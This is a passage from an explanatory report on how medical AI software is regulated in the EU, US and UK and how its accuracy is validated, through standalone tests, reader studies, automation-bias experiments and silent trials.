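The MDR sets no minimum number of patients and no required study design. The company must specify and justify how much evidence its product needs. The law requires enough data, of high enough quality, for a qualified person to judge that the device is safe and delivers its intended benefit. The definition of benefit includes diagnosis-related outcomes and improvements in how doctors manage patients, so a diagnostic product can pass without evidence that patients live longer or recover better.

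MDCG guidance for software uses the three parts described earlier: valid clinical association, analytical validation (which it calls technical performance) and clinical validation (clinical performance). The maker of a stroke alert could cite published research to show a valid clinical association. It would need sensitivity and specificity figures from patients like those in European hospitals for clinical validation. Results from two US sites might be acceptable, but the company would have to explain why they apply to different scanners and referral patterns. If it also claimed that patients got treatment sooner, it would need data on treatment times.

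The MDR uses "clinical investigation" for a study that tests a device on human subjects, and a study of stored scans generally doesn't count as one. In classes IIa and IIb, a company can do without an investigation if existing data are sufficient. These may come from its own earlier studies, from the literature or from an equivalent device. In class III an investigation is the default, with three main exceptions:

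- The product is a modified version of the company's own marketed device, and the notified body agrees that the two are equivalent and that the existing data are adequate.
- The product is equivalent to another company's device, and that company has signed a contract giving full, continuing access to its technical file.
- The product was lawfully on sale under the directives that preceded the MDR and already has sufficient clinical data.

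Equivalent devices must be so alike that no clinically significant difference in safety or performance would be expected. Under MDCG guidance, equivalence between two programs depends on how their algorithms work and perform, and they don't need to share code. This is hard to show for AI because two neural networks trained on different scans can have the same sensitivity but miss different patients.

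### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. This includes the great majority of medical AI but excludes some class I software.

Several of the duties directly affect validation. The data governance rules require the company to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients and settings, and to look for biases that could harm people. The Act also uses the term "validation data", which refers to data for tuning a model during development, not to clinical validation. The robustness requirement covers errors, faulty inputs and cyberattacks.

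Human oversight means that the people using the software can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. Stroke-alert software might therefore need a screen explaining that a scan can be abnormal even if there is no alert. Record-keeping means that the software logs events automatically. If the software missed a blockage, investigators could find out which version had processed the scan and when.

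The Act also puts duties on hospitals as deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign competent staff to oversee each system, monitor it in use, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Companies don't need a second certification procedure for the AI requirements, because the notified body checks them during the device assessment, as Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirms.

### The Digital Omnibus and the quarrel over double regulation

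These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament went further on 26 March 2026, voting by a large majority to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to Medical Device Network. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they take effect for products in Section B only through the law for that kind of product.

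The member states in the Council disagreed, and their position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, which now apply to them from 2 August 2028. Products on sale by then generally have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design.

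The regulation also lets the Commission waive particular AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Until it does, manufacturers must satisfy both laws. A narrower definition of "safety component" will remove some AI features from the high-risk class, such as those that only improve convenience or efficiency. This change doesn't affect stroke-alert software, because the software is itself a medical device rather than a component of one.

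MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR is already rigorous, so a second set of rules adds paperwork and delay without making patients safer. Its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) objects more specifically that companies already manage risk under an established device standard, which a separate AI standard could contradict. It also objects that the two laws use different terms for a change that requires a new assessment. If a company retrained its stroke alert, the update might count as minor under device guidance but as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act.

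The industry also complains that the AI Act doesn't clearly exempt devices still in clinical studies, so a company might have to comply in full before collecting the evidence it needs for certification. MDCG guidance has eased this problem in practice, and the Omnibus opened the Act's provisions on real-world testing to medical devices, but the industry wants an explicit exemption.

Three academics argued for keeping devices under the Act in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written while Parliament was considering the move. They argued that safeguards copied into device law would depend on future legislation with no guaranteed date or scope, while hospitals were already using the software. They also argued that device law doesn't fully address biased training data or unequal results across patient groups.

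Their strongest argument is that the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, whereas much of the risk arises in hospitals, when a clinician has to decide whether to believe the software. The experiments with dermatologists and the history of mammography software support this. Keeping devices under the Act preserved hospitals' duties to oversee and monitor high-risk systems, but the Omnibus weakened the Act's general rule on staff training. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

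Team-NB says manufacturers would have faced the same requirements either way, because the alternative was to write them into the MDR. MedTech Europe also says devices would remain fully subject to the Act's requirements under its preferred approach. The two sides therefore disagree less about what a company should have to show than about which law should require it, how soon the requirements should apply, and whether hospitals should have duties too.

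The notified bodies are more worried about timing. They may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can check its requirements, and Team-NB expects that process to start in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave about a year and a half for governments to designate them and for them to assess the products. Technical standards are also late, which makes each assessment harder. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation". Notified bodies would benefit from simpler designation, but they also saw first-hand how slowly the switch to the MDR went.

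### The proposal to rewrite the device rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The proposal would therefore give the industry much of what it failed to get from the Omnibus.

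Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would relax the classification of some devices and end the fixed five-year recertification cycle. It would also rewrite Rule 11 so that more low-risk software could stay in class I, where software usually reaches the market without any outsider checking its clinical evidence. Software for acute stroke would probably remain in a high class because stroke can kill.

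Member states broadly welcomed the proposal but had not agreed on a common position by June 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report, records that several governments supported limiting how the AI Act applies to devices. Some wanted stronger powers to write AI requirements into device law, and several worried about the combined effect of the many simplifications. The proposal would also let manufacturers rely on more kinds of evidence.

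Parliament's public health committee voted on its version on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. For now, the existing Rule 11 and the August 2028 date apply.

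### The same stroke alert on both sides of the Atlantic

Suppose that the second company from the previous section, whose product resembles ContaCT, applies in both places.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA | A notified body that the company chooses and pays |
| Likely class | II | IIb or III |
| Using a competitor's evidence | Comparison with ContaCT as predicate, without Viz.ai's consent | In class III, only with a contract giving access to the competitor's technical file |
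| Accuracy | Tests set by the special controls, with results for important patient groups and scanner types | As much evidence as the company can justify to the notified body |
| Benefit | Evidence of faster triage | Evidence for each benefit the company claims |
| AI-specific law | None; the FDA relies on device law and guidance | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| Clinical follow-up after sale | Only if the FDA requires it | Required, unless the company can justify doing without |
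| Published evidence | A summary of the FDA's decision or of the company's submission | A summary of safety and clinical performance in class III, often little in class IIb |

The EU is more demanding than the US for a newcomer if the notified body puts the alert in class III. Viz.ai is unlikely to open its technical file to a rival, so the newcomer would probably need its own clinical investigation, whereas the FDA might accept a few hundred stored scans. The difference is smaller in class IIb, where the same study of stored scans could be used in both the EU and the US if it included patients and scanners like those in Europe.

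The US system is more specific about what to test. Every stroke-alert product has to meet the same special controls, while two notified bodies could reasonably accept different amounts of evidence for similar products. A hospital can also usually learn more from the FDA's published documents than from a CE mark.

### Reaching the UK market

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took effect. Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) still uses regulations from 2002, based on the older EU directives, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

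A company can enter the British market with a UKCA mark, the British counterpart of the CE mark, or with a CE mark it already has. For the UKCA mark, a UK approved body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices. In both cases the company must register the product with the MHRA, and a company based abroad must also appoint a UK representative. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, so some software that needs a notified body in the EU can enter Great Britain in class I on the manufacturer's own declaration.

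For a company that already sells in the EU, the CE mark is the easier route into the UK market. Under transitional rules, the UK accepts most MDR-certified devices until 30 June 2030, and in early 2026 the MHRA consulted on accepting them indefinitely. The UK has no AI Act of its own, but products certified in the EU after August 2028 will already have passed the EU's AI checks.

FDA clearance doesn't by itself give access to the British market under these rules. The government has planned a route that would rely on approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia. However, the MHRA's 2024 outline proposed excluding software that a foreign regulator had authorised based on a predicate device, which would rule out most American AI devices. A national commission on AI in healthcare has also considered authorising products in stages.

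### Why a certificate doesn't decide what a health service buys

A notified body or the FDA decides whether a company may sell a product, without considering its price or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Health technology assessment covers both by comparing the product's effects and costs with those of current care. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments for the National Health Service (NHS).

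Two hospitals could reach different conclusions about whether the same certified stroke alert is good value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the alert costs £30,000 a year and that at the first hospital it brings treatment forward by ten minutes for 60 patients. On the published estimate that the FDA used for ContaCT, each minute saved gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life. The 60 patients together gain 2,520 days, or about 6.9 years, at roughly £4,300 per year of healthy life. NICE has long treated anything under £20,000 per year of healthy life as good value.

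At the second hospital the specialist also hears sooner, but patients then wait for an ambulance to the nearest thrombectomy centre, so treatment starts only one minute earlier. Each extra year of healthy life costs about £43,000. The software is equally accurate at both hospitals, but the second might do better to spend the money on ambulances. A full assessment would also count the staff time spent on false alarms.

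NICE assessed AI software for stroke scans in January 2024, including products already on the market, and concluded that it could not recommend the software without more research. Studies had mostly measured the software's accuracy on its own, while hospitals use it alongside a clinician who also reads the scan. NICE let hospitals that already had the software keep using it, provided that clinicians still reviewed the scans and the hospitals evaluated its use. By 2025 every stroke centre in England had this kind of AI software.

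## Testing the software, and clinicians using it, on stored cases

Companies do most of their clinical validation on stored cases, such as scans from patients whose diagnoses are already settled, so the tests don't affect anyone's care. In a standalone test, the company runs the software by itself on these cases and counts its mistakes. A reader study also tests clinicians using the software.

The chest X-ray software described earlier, which flags suspected collapsed lungs in emergency patients, can serve as the example for the standalone test.

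### Fixing the claim and the pass mark

The company first writes a protocol that sets out the claim, the patients it covers, the score at which the software flags a case, the number of cases, the reasons for leaving a case out, and the result that will count as a pass, such as a sensitivity above 85%.

An estimate from a sample can be too high by chance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA therefore suggests comparing the pass mark with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The agency generally doesn't accept a main analysis that ignores this uncertainty. Finalising the draft is one of its top priorities for the year starting in October 2026, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

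A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that its software meets. It could also try several cutoff scores for flagging a case and report the one that looks best. Outsiders can detect either practice by comparing the published results with a dated protocol, if they can get one.

### How many cases the test needs

Only people who have the condition count towards an estimate of sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is p and the test includes n such people, the estimate will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the truth about 95% of the time. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the company sets that margin to 0.05 and solves for n:

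n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 people with a collapsed lung

If 1% of emergency patients have the condition, the company needs about 13,900 consecutive patients to find 139 who have it. It could then use the other 13,760 or so to estimate specificity to within half a point, which is more precise than necessary. Companies therefore usually enrich the test set by adding extra cases with the condition. About half of the 300 scans in the ContaCT study showed a blockage, so the software's measured sensitivity of 87.8% had a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way.

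Software tested on 139 people with the condition may still fail. If it finds 125 of them, its sensitivity is 89.9% and the interval runs from 84.9% to 94.9%, which puts the lower end 0.1 percentage points below the 85% mark. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about half the time, because the sensitivity measured in about half of all samples is below the true value. To have an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 283 people with the condition, or 28,300 consecutive patients, which it calculates by replacing 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84.

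Several images of one patient count as one person in the formula. The FDA draft warns that treating those images as independent can make confidence intervals too narrow.

### Choosing the cases

The best test cases are consecutive eligible patients at hospitals that supplied no development data. Testing on data from such hospitals is called external validation, and the draft guidance says test data should generally come from them.

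**Patients in both sets.** The most basic failure is to test the software on patients whose images were used to train it. One public collection of brain tumour scans contains 3,064 image slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a test set of 1,600 images. The researchers could trace 201 of them to this collection, and 192 of the 201 (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. A program can do well on such images by recognising the patient's anatomy or tumour.

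Deleting duplicate images doesn't solve this. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports no exact duplicates in the original collection but many highly similar slices from the same patients. Researchers can expose the problem by dividing the data again by patient and checking whether the score falls.

Near-perfect scores on a problem that earlier researchers found hard are another warning sign. Entries in a competition to recognise leukaemia in images of blood cells had modest scores, but later studies that divided the data by image reported almost perfect ones. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that having the same patients in both the training and test data may explain part of the difference.

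Training and test images may come from the same hospitals even when they come from different patients. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found this in tests of software that reads pathology slides. Training and test data overlapped more by institution than by case, and the overlap inflated published models' scores.

A program can find most cases of a condition in a pooled test set just by recognising which hospital each image came from. In an invented example, a company pools 1,000 X-rays from a trauma centre, where 200 patients have a collapsed lung, with 1,000 from a walk-in clinic, where 10 do. A program that recognised the trauma centre's X-ray machine and flagged every image from it, without assessing the lungs at all, would find 200 of the 210 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 95%. It would correctly leave 990 of the other 1,790 images unflagged,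 a specificity of 55%.

This program flags everyone at one hospital and nobody at the other, so scoring each hospital separately makes the fault obvious. Real software is more likely to combine such a clue with genuine signs of disease. The fault then shows up as lower accuracy at a new hospital, or as different accuracy for groups of patients who tend to use different hospitals.

The software will look better than it is if the archive contains mostly large lung collapses, which are obvious, and perfectly healthy lungs, with few of the small collapses that are easy to miss. Researchers call this spectrum bias. They can detect it by reporting sensitivity separately for small and large collapses, or by comparing the mix of cases with that in an ordinary emergency department.

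Software can also exclude hard cases from its own test. Many programs reject images they classify as poor quality, and the FDA draft points out that some of these may be good images of difficult patients. If the software rejects 14 of the 139 patients with a collapsed lung and finds 117 of the remaining 125, the company could report a sensitivity of 93.6%. The draft recommends checking the worst case, in which the software would have missed all 14 rejected patients. Sensitivity would then be 84.2%.

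The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its final guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, allows companies to enrich a test with difficult cases from the intended patients. It advises against picking cases by how well the software did on them.

### Deciding who has the condition

Every score depends on the reference standard, and in many fields the experts who set it disagree. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, criticise developers for treating one specialist's opinion, or an old diagnosis of uncertain accuracy, as the truth. They recommend using several experts and recording their uncertainty. If a panel splits on a tenth of the cases, the reference standard is too uncertain to justify reporting sensitivity to one decimal place.

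The people who set the standard must not see the software's output. This rule is easy to break once a hospital has started using the software, because its output then influences the radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and the software flags 90. The radiologists, reassured by the missing flags, overlook five of the other ten. The hospital's records then list 95 collapsed lungs, and a later study based on those records finds a sensitivity of 94.7% (90 out of 95) instead of 90%. An independent panel can uncover this error by re-reading a random sample of cases without the software's output, including cases that neither the software nor the radiologists flagged.

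A related error, called verification bias, arises when only flagged patients get a CT scan. Doctors may never diagnose the patients the software missed, so nobody counts them as misses. The sign of this bias is that follow-up is complete for flagged patients but patchy for the rest.

### Locking the software and testing it once

Before the test, the company locks the software by fixing its code, its learned settings and the score at which it flags a case. If the engineers adjust the software after seeing the results and retest it on the same cases, they begin to fit it to those cases.

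Luck alone can produce a convincing improvement. If 20 versions of the software each had a true sensitivity of 90% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would typically score more than 94% on the same 139 patients. A company that reported only that score would then overstate the software's sensitivity by more than four percentage points.

Test cases are expensive to collect, so companies want to reuse them, but the FDA discourages this for a new or retrained algorithm. A company that reuses cases anyway should draw them at random from a growing pool, limit how often it uses each one, log every access and keep the developers away from the data. It should also report results separately for reused and fresh cases. If the software does better on the reused ones, the developers have probably tuned it to them.

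The final report breaks results down by the factors that matter, such as sex, age, hospital and make of scanner. For example, the 125 collapsed lungs found out of 139 could consist of 94 out of 100 on one make of X-ray machine and 31 out of 39 (79%) on another, and the overall figure would hide the poor results on the second machine. Results from small groups are imprecise, however. Finding 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A company that wants to claim good performance in a particular group has to include enough cases from that group to support the claim.

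### What a flag means when disease is rare

Suppose the software passes with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1% have a collapsed lung, it flags 90 of the 100 who have one. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who don't. The positive predictive value is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%, so 11 of every 12 flags are false.

| Share of patients with the condition | Share of flags that are correct |
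|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The top row, in which half the patients have a collapsed lung, is typical of an enriched test set. The predictive value from such a set applies to a hospital where the condition is equally common. Before reporting it, a company should recalculate it for the share of patients who have the condition where doctors will use the software.

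### ROC curves and calibration

Most programs produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which the program flags a case. A lower threshold finds more disease and causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three patients with a collapsed lung score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs, and the patient with the collapsed lung scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A program that guessed would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

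The AUC gives weight to every threshold, including those no doctor would use. Cabitza and colleagues object that two programs with the same AUC can differ greatly at the thresholds that matter, which depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

The AUC also does not depend on the size of the scores. If the program halved all six scores in the example, the AUC would still be 0.89. But a doctor who read the scores as probabilities would now think the first patient had a 45% chance of a collapsed lung instead of 90%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a program is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it scores at 20% will have the condition.

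Good calibration doesn't make a program useful either. Software that gave every patient a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 1% had the condition, but doctors couldn't use it to distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. Cabitza and colleagues regard calibration as more robust and transportable than measures such as predictive value. That seems optimistic, since a program calibrated where 10% of patients have the disease will often overestimate risk where only 1% do, so hospitals would need to check its calibration again.

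Net benefit is one measure that comes closer to usefulness. It is the number of correct flags minus the number of false ones, with each false flag given a stated weight. In the example, the software raised 90 correct flags and 990 false ones. If a radiology department would accept 19 needless urgent readings to find one collapsed lung sooner, each false flag counts as 1/19 of a correct one. The net benefit is then 90 − 990/19, or about 38, which is as good as finding 38 collapsed lungs sooner with no false alarms. If the department would accept only nine needless readings, the net benefit is 90 − 990/9, or −20, and the department would do better without the software. Accuracy, AUC and calibration are the same in both cases.

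Even this calculation assumes that someone acts on each correct flag and that the patient gains from it, which stored cases can't show.

### How often researchers take these steps

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies in which researchers adapted a foundation model to medical images. A foundation model is trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation, and 10 (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. The reviewers rated the strength of evidence as moderate in 93% of the studies and high in none.

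Nearly four-fifths of the studies date from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026, so old habits don't explain these figures. Among the studies that made controlled comparisons between methods, external validation was only slightly more common in formally published work (30%) than in preprints (27%).

The reviewers could count only what researchers reported, and they could not obtain 306 of the 1,096 reports they looked for, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most of this work is research on methods and provides little direct evidence about products on sale. Still, a hospital or company that reads about an impressive new imaging model should assume, until it checks, that nobody has tested the model on another hospital's patients.

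### Many readers, many cases

Testing the software alone can be enough if it only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. If the software advises a clinician, the result depends on both. A radiologist may ignore a correct mark or accept a wrong one, so an accurate program can still fail to improve diagnosis. US rules for software that marks abnormalities therefore require evidence that clinicians perform better with it.

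In the usual design, a group of clinicians reads a set of cases with and without the software. The study is "fully crossed" if every clinician reads every case both ways, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

In a sequential study, the radiologist judges an X-ray alone, then sees the software's marks and may revise the judgement. This design suits software that doctors will consult only after their own reading. It can make the software look more useful than it is, because radiologists get extra time to look before the second judgement and may try less hard on the first if they know help is coming.

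In a crossover study, researchers divide the cases at random into groups A and B. In the first session, the radiologist reads group A alone and group B with the software. In the second session, the radiologist does the reverse. Any general difference between the sessions, such as growing practice, then affects readings with and without the software equally. Researchers leave a washout period between sessions so that the radiologist forgets the images, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Without this gap, the radiologist might recognise a hard case and remember the answer, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of memory from that of the software.

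The clinicians who read the test cases should resemble the software's future users and practise with it on other cases. The experts who set the reference standard shouldn't be among them.

### Measuring the gain

The FDA recommends an ROC measure for the main analysis. Readers rate each case on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, and the researchers calculate each reader's area under the ROC curve (AUC) with and without the software. The gain is the difference between the two, averaged across readers. Readers also make the decision they would face at work, such as whether to recall a patient. The sensitivity and specificity of those decisions show more directly what might change in practice.

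The gain is uncertain because another set of cases might have been harder or easier for the software, and another group of readers might have benefited more or less from it. Collecting more cases reduces only the first source of uncertainty. As a rough illustration, suppose the true gain varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With six readers, the standard error from this variation alone is 6/√6, or about 2.4 points, so the average gain is uncertain by nearly 5 points either way, even if each radiologist reads a million cases. With 24 readers, that margin falls to about 2.4 points.

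An analysis that treated every reading as independent would not account for this. Twenty-four readers who each read 480 cases produce 11,520 readings in each condition, but those readings come from only 24 people, and the result is meant to apply to thousands of others.

### A reader study behind an FDA clearance

A study of that size supported the FDA's 2022 clearance of BoneView, the French company Gleamer's software for marking suspected fractures on X-rays. Ali Guermazi and colleagues published it in *Radiology* the same year. Their 24 readers included radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons, emergency physicians and family doctors. Each read X-rays from 480 patients, half of whom had a fracture, once with the software and once without it, at least a month apart.

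Readers' sensitivity rose from 64.8% without the software to 75.2% with it, a gain of 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 13.9). Their specificity rose from 90.6% to 95.6%. If the software had only made readers call more fractures, sensitivity would have risen but specificity would have fallen, so the rise in both is good evidence that readers got better at distinguishing fractures. They were also about six seconds faster per patient.

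Half the study's patients had fractures, a higher share than in a typical emergency department. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had fractures and the readers were just as accurate, they would find 65 of the fractures without the software and wrongly report fractures in about 85 other patients. With the software, they would find 75 and wrongly report about 40. That would be a considerable improvement, but the readers' accuracy may well differ when fractures are less common.

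Research on new models often uses far fewer readers. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested a program called VersaMammo with six radiologists at three levels of experience, who rated how suspicious mammograms looked. With the software, performance averaged across the rating categories rose from 46.1% to 56.4% for mid-level radiologists and from 51.1% to 55.0% for senior ones. The mid-level radiologists scored higher than the seniors when both used the software, but the groups were so small that this ranking probably depends on who happened to take part.

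Six radiologists tested another mammography program, *OncoVision* (2025), making their first assessments without it and later ones with it. The researchers call this an evaluation of assistance, not a definitive clinical validation. They say confirming a diagnostic benefit would require multicentre trials with randomised cases and washout periods.

### What happens when the software is wrong

An average gain can hide mistakes that readers made because they followed the software. This automation bias is hard to detect in an ordinary reader study because good software is seldom wrong, so some researchers have deliberately given readers wrong suggestions.

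*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
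|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after bad advice. The size of the effect may not carry over to real products, because the fake system gave ten correct answers in a row and was then wrong in 30% of the later cases, and its users had little time to learn its faults.

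*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. When the software wrongly marked a normal vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it didn't change. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

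Software can help overall despite automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that students' accuracy in interpreting X-rays rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. On those figures, students would gain on average from any program that was right more than about 42% of the time. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that students would trust a poor program as much as a good one. Still, it shows why a company can report a sound average improvement even though its product regularly misleads people. To judge the risk, a hospital needs separate results for the cases the software got wrong.

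How a hospital presents the software can also change the effect. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The radiologists made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. They raised fewer false alarms when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result rather than keep it in the patient's record. Perhaps they worried about having to explain later why they had overruled a recorded result. Drawing a box around the suspicious area also reduced errors, possibly because it gave the radiologists something specific to check.

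### Reading in a study and reading at work

Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answers. The FDA lists this among the reasons their behaviour may differ from clinical practice, but the direction of the difference isn't obvious. Some may concentrate harder because researchers are scoring them, while others may call a doubtful case positive because doing so can't lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

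Enrichment also changes behaviour, because a radiologist who notices that half the cases show disease will start to expect it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that the same could happen in ordinary work if software collects the suspicious mammograms into one list, since the higher share of cancers may unconsciously shift the radiologist's threshold for recalling a woman.

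Enrichment also affects how far readers trust the software. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, nine out of ten flags are correct in a study where half the patients have the condition, so readers learn to take flags seriously. In a hospital where 1% have it, 11 out of 12 flags are wrong, and after some weeks radiologists may learn to dismiss them. The study would then overstate the software's benefit. It could also overstate automation bias, because radiologists who no longer believe the flags won't follow the wrong ones. But they could trust the absence of a flag more than readers did in the study. At 1%, an unflagged patient has only about a 0.1% chance of having the condition, so radiologists have good reason to relax, and they may then overlook the few cases the software misses.

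Studies on stored cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. A doctor in an emergency department can press on a wrist to find out where it hurts, look at last year's X-ray or ask a colleague, and any of these might reveal a fracture that the doctor would otherwise have found only with BoneView. The doctor may also be tired, interrupted and short of time. The software could then help more than it did in the study, or the doctor could accept its answer without examining the X-ray properly.

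Researchers can't remove all of these differences, but they can reduce some by using a more realistic mix of cases and giving readers the usual clinical information. The FDA calls a reader study on an enriched set of stored cases a possible surrogate for a test in actual clinical conditions. It acknowledges that testing in clinical conditions may be impractical for rare diseases because of the number of patients needed. Mammography software did well on selected images, but its results in ordinary clinics were later disappointing.

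## Testing on live patients, from silent runs to randomised trials

Researchers have to run the software on patients as they arrive, because stored cases can't show how it performs on new patients or what doctors do with its output on a busy day. They can hide the output from the people giving care, or let it influence care and compare the results with those of patients treated without it.

### Silent trials

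In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, the software processes live patients' data inside the hospital's systems, but nobody treating those patients sees the output. Researchers later compare the output with what the doctors found. According to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, a hospital can also use this period to choose the threshold for raising a flag and to test how the software fits into daily work.

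In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a failure that their earlier test on stored images had not revealed. Their program used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the development data, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020. The program flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity zero.

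The new patients were younger than those in the development data, so the researchers gave the program each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the development images were JPEGs. Converting the new images to JPEG brought the AUC back up to about 0.85. Because the researchers had found this fix using the silent-trial patients' data, they retrained the program and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients. The AUC was then about 0.91, but the program still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that had no blockage.

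A silent trial is a cheap way to catch faults like this, and it may be all a hospital needs before switching on a low-risk product whose benefit others have already shown. It can't show how clinicians will respond to the output. It also depends on usual care to reveal who was ill. If the software flags a patient whom the doctors send home, that patient may never get the scan that would show whether the software was right. Predictions are even harder to score, because doctors may, on their own judgement, treat a patient in time to prevent the deterioration that the software predicted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

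Researchers run silent trials in widely different ways. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of these trials, which found that some researchers used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in its clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed in February 2026.

### A prospective accuracy study: IDx-DR

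In a prospective accuracy study, researchers recruit patients as they come in and give all of them the reference test, whatever the software's output, so they can tell whether the software missed disease in patients it did not flag. The best-known example in medical AI is the study of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR was meant to let staff at an ordinary doctor's office run the test and get a result without an eye specialist.

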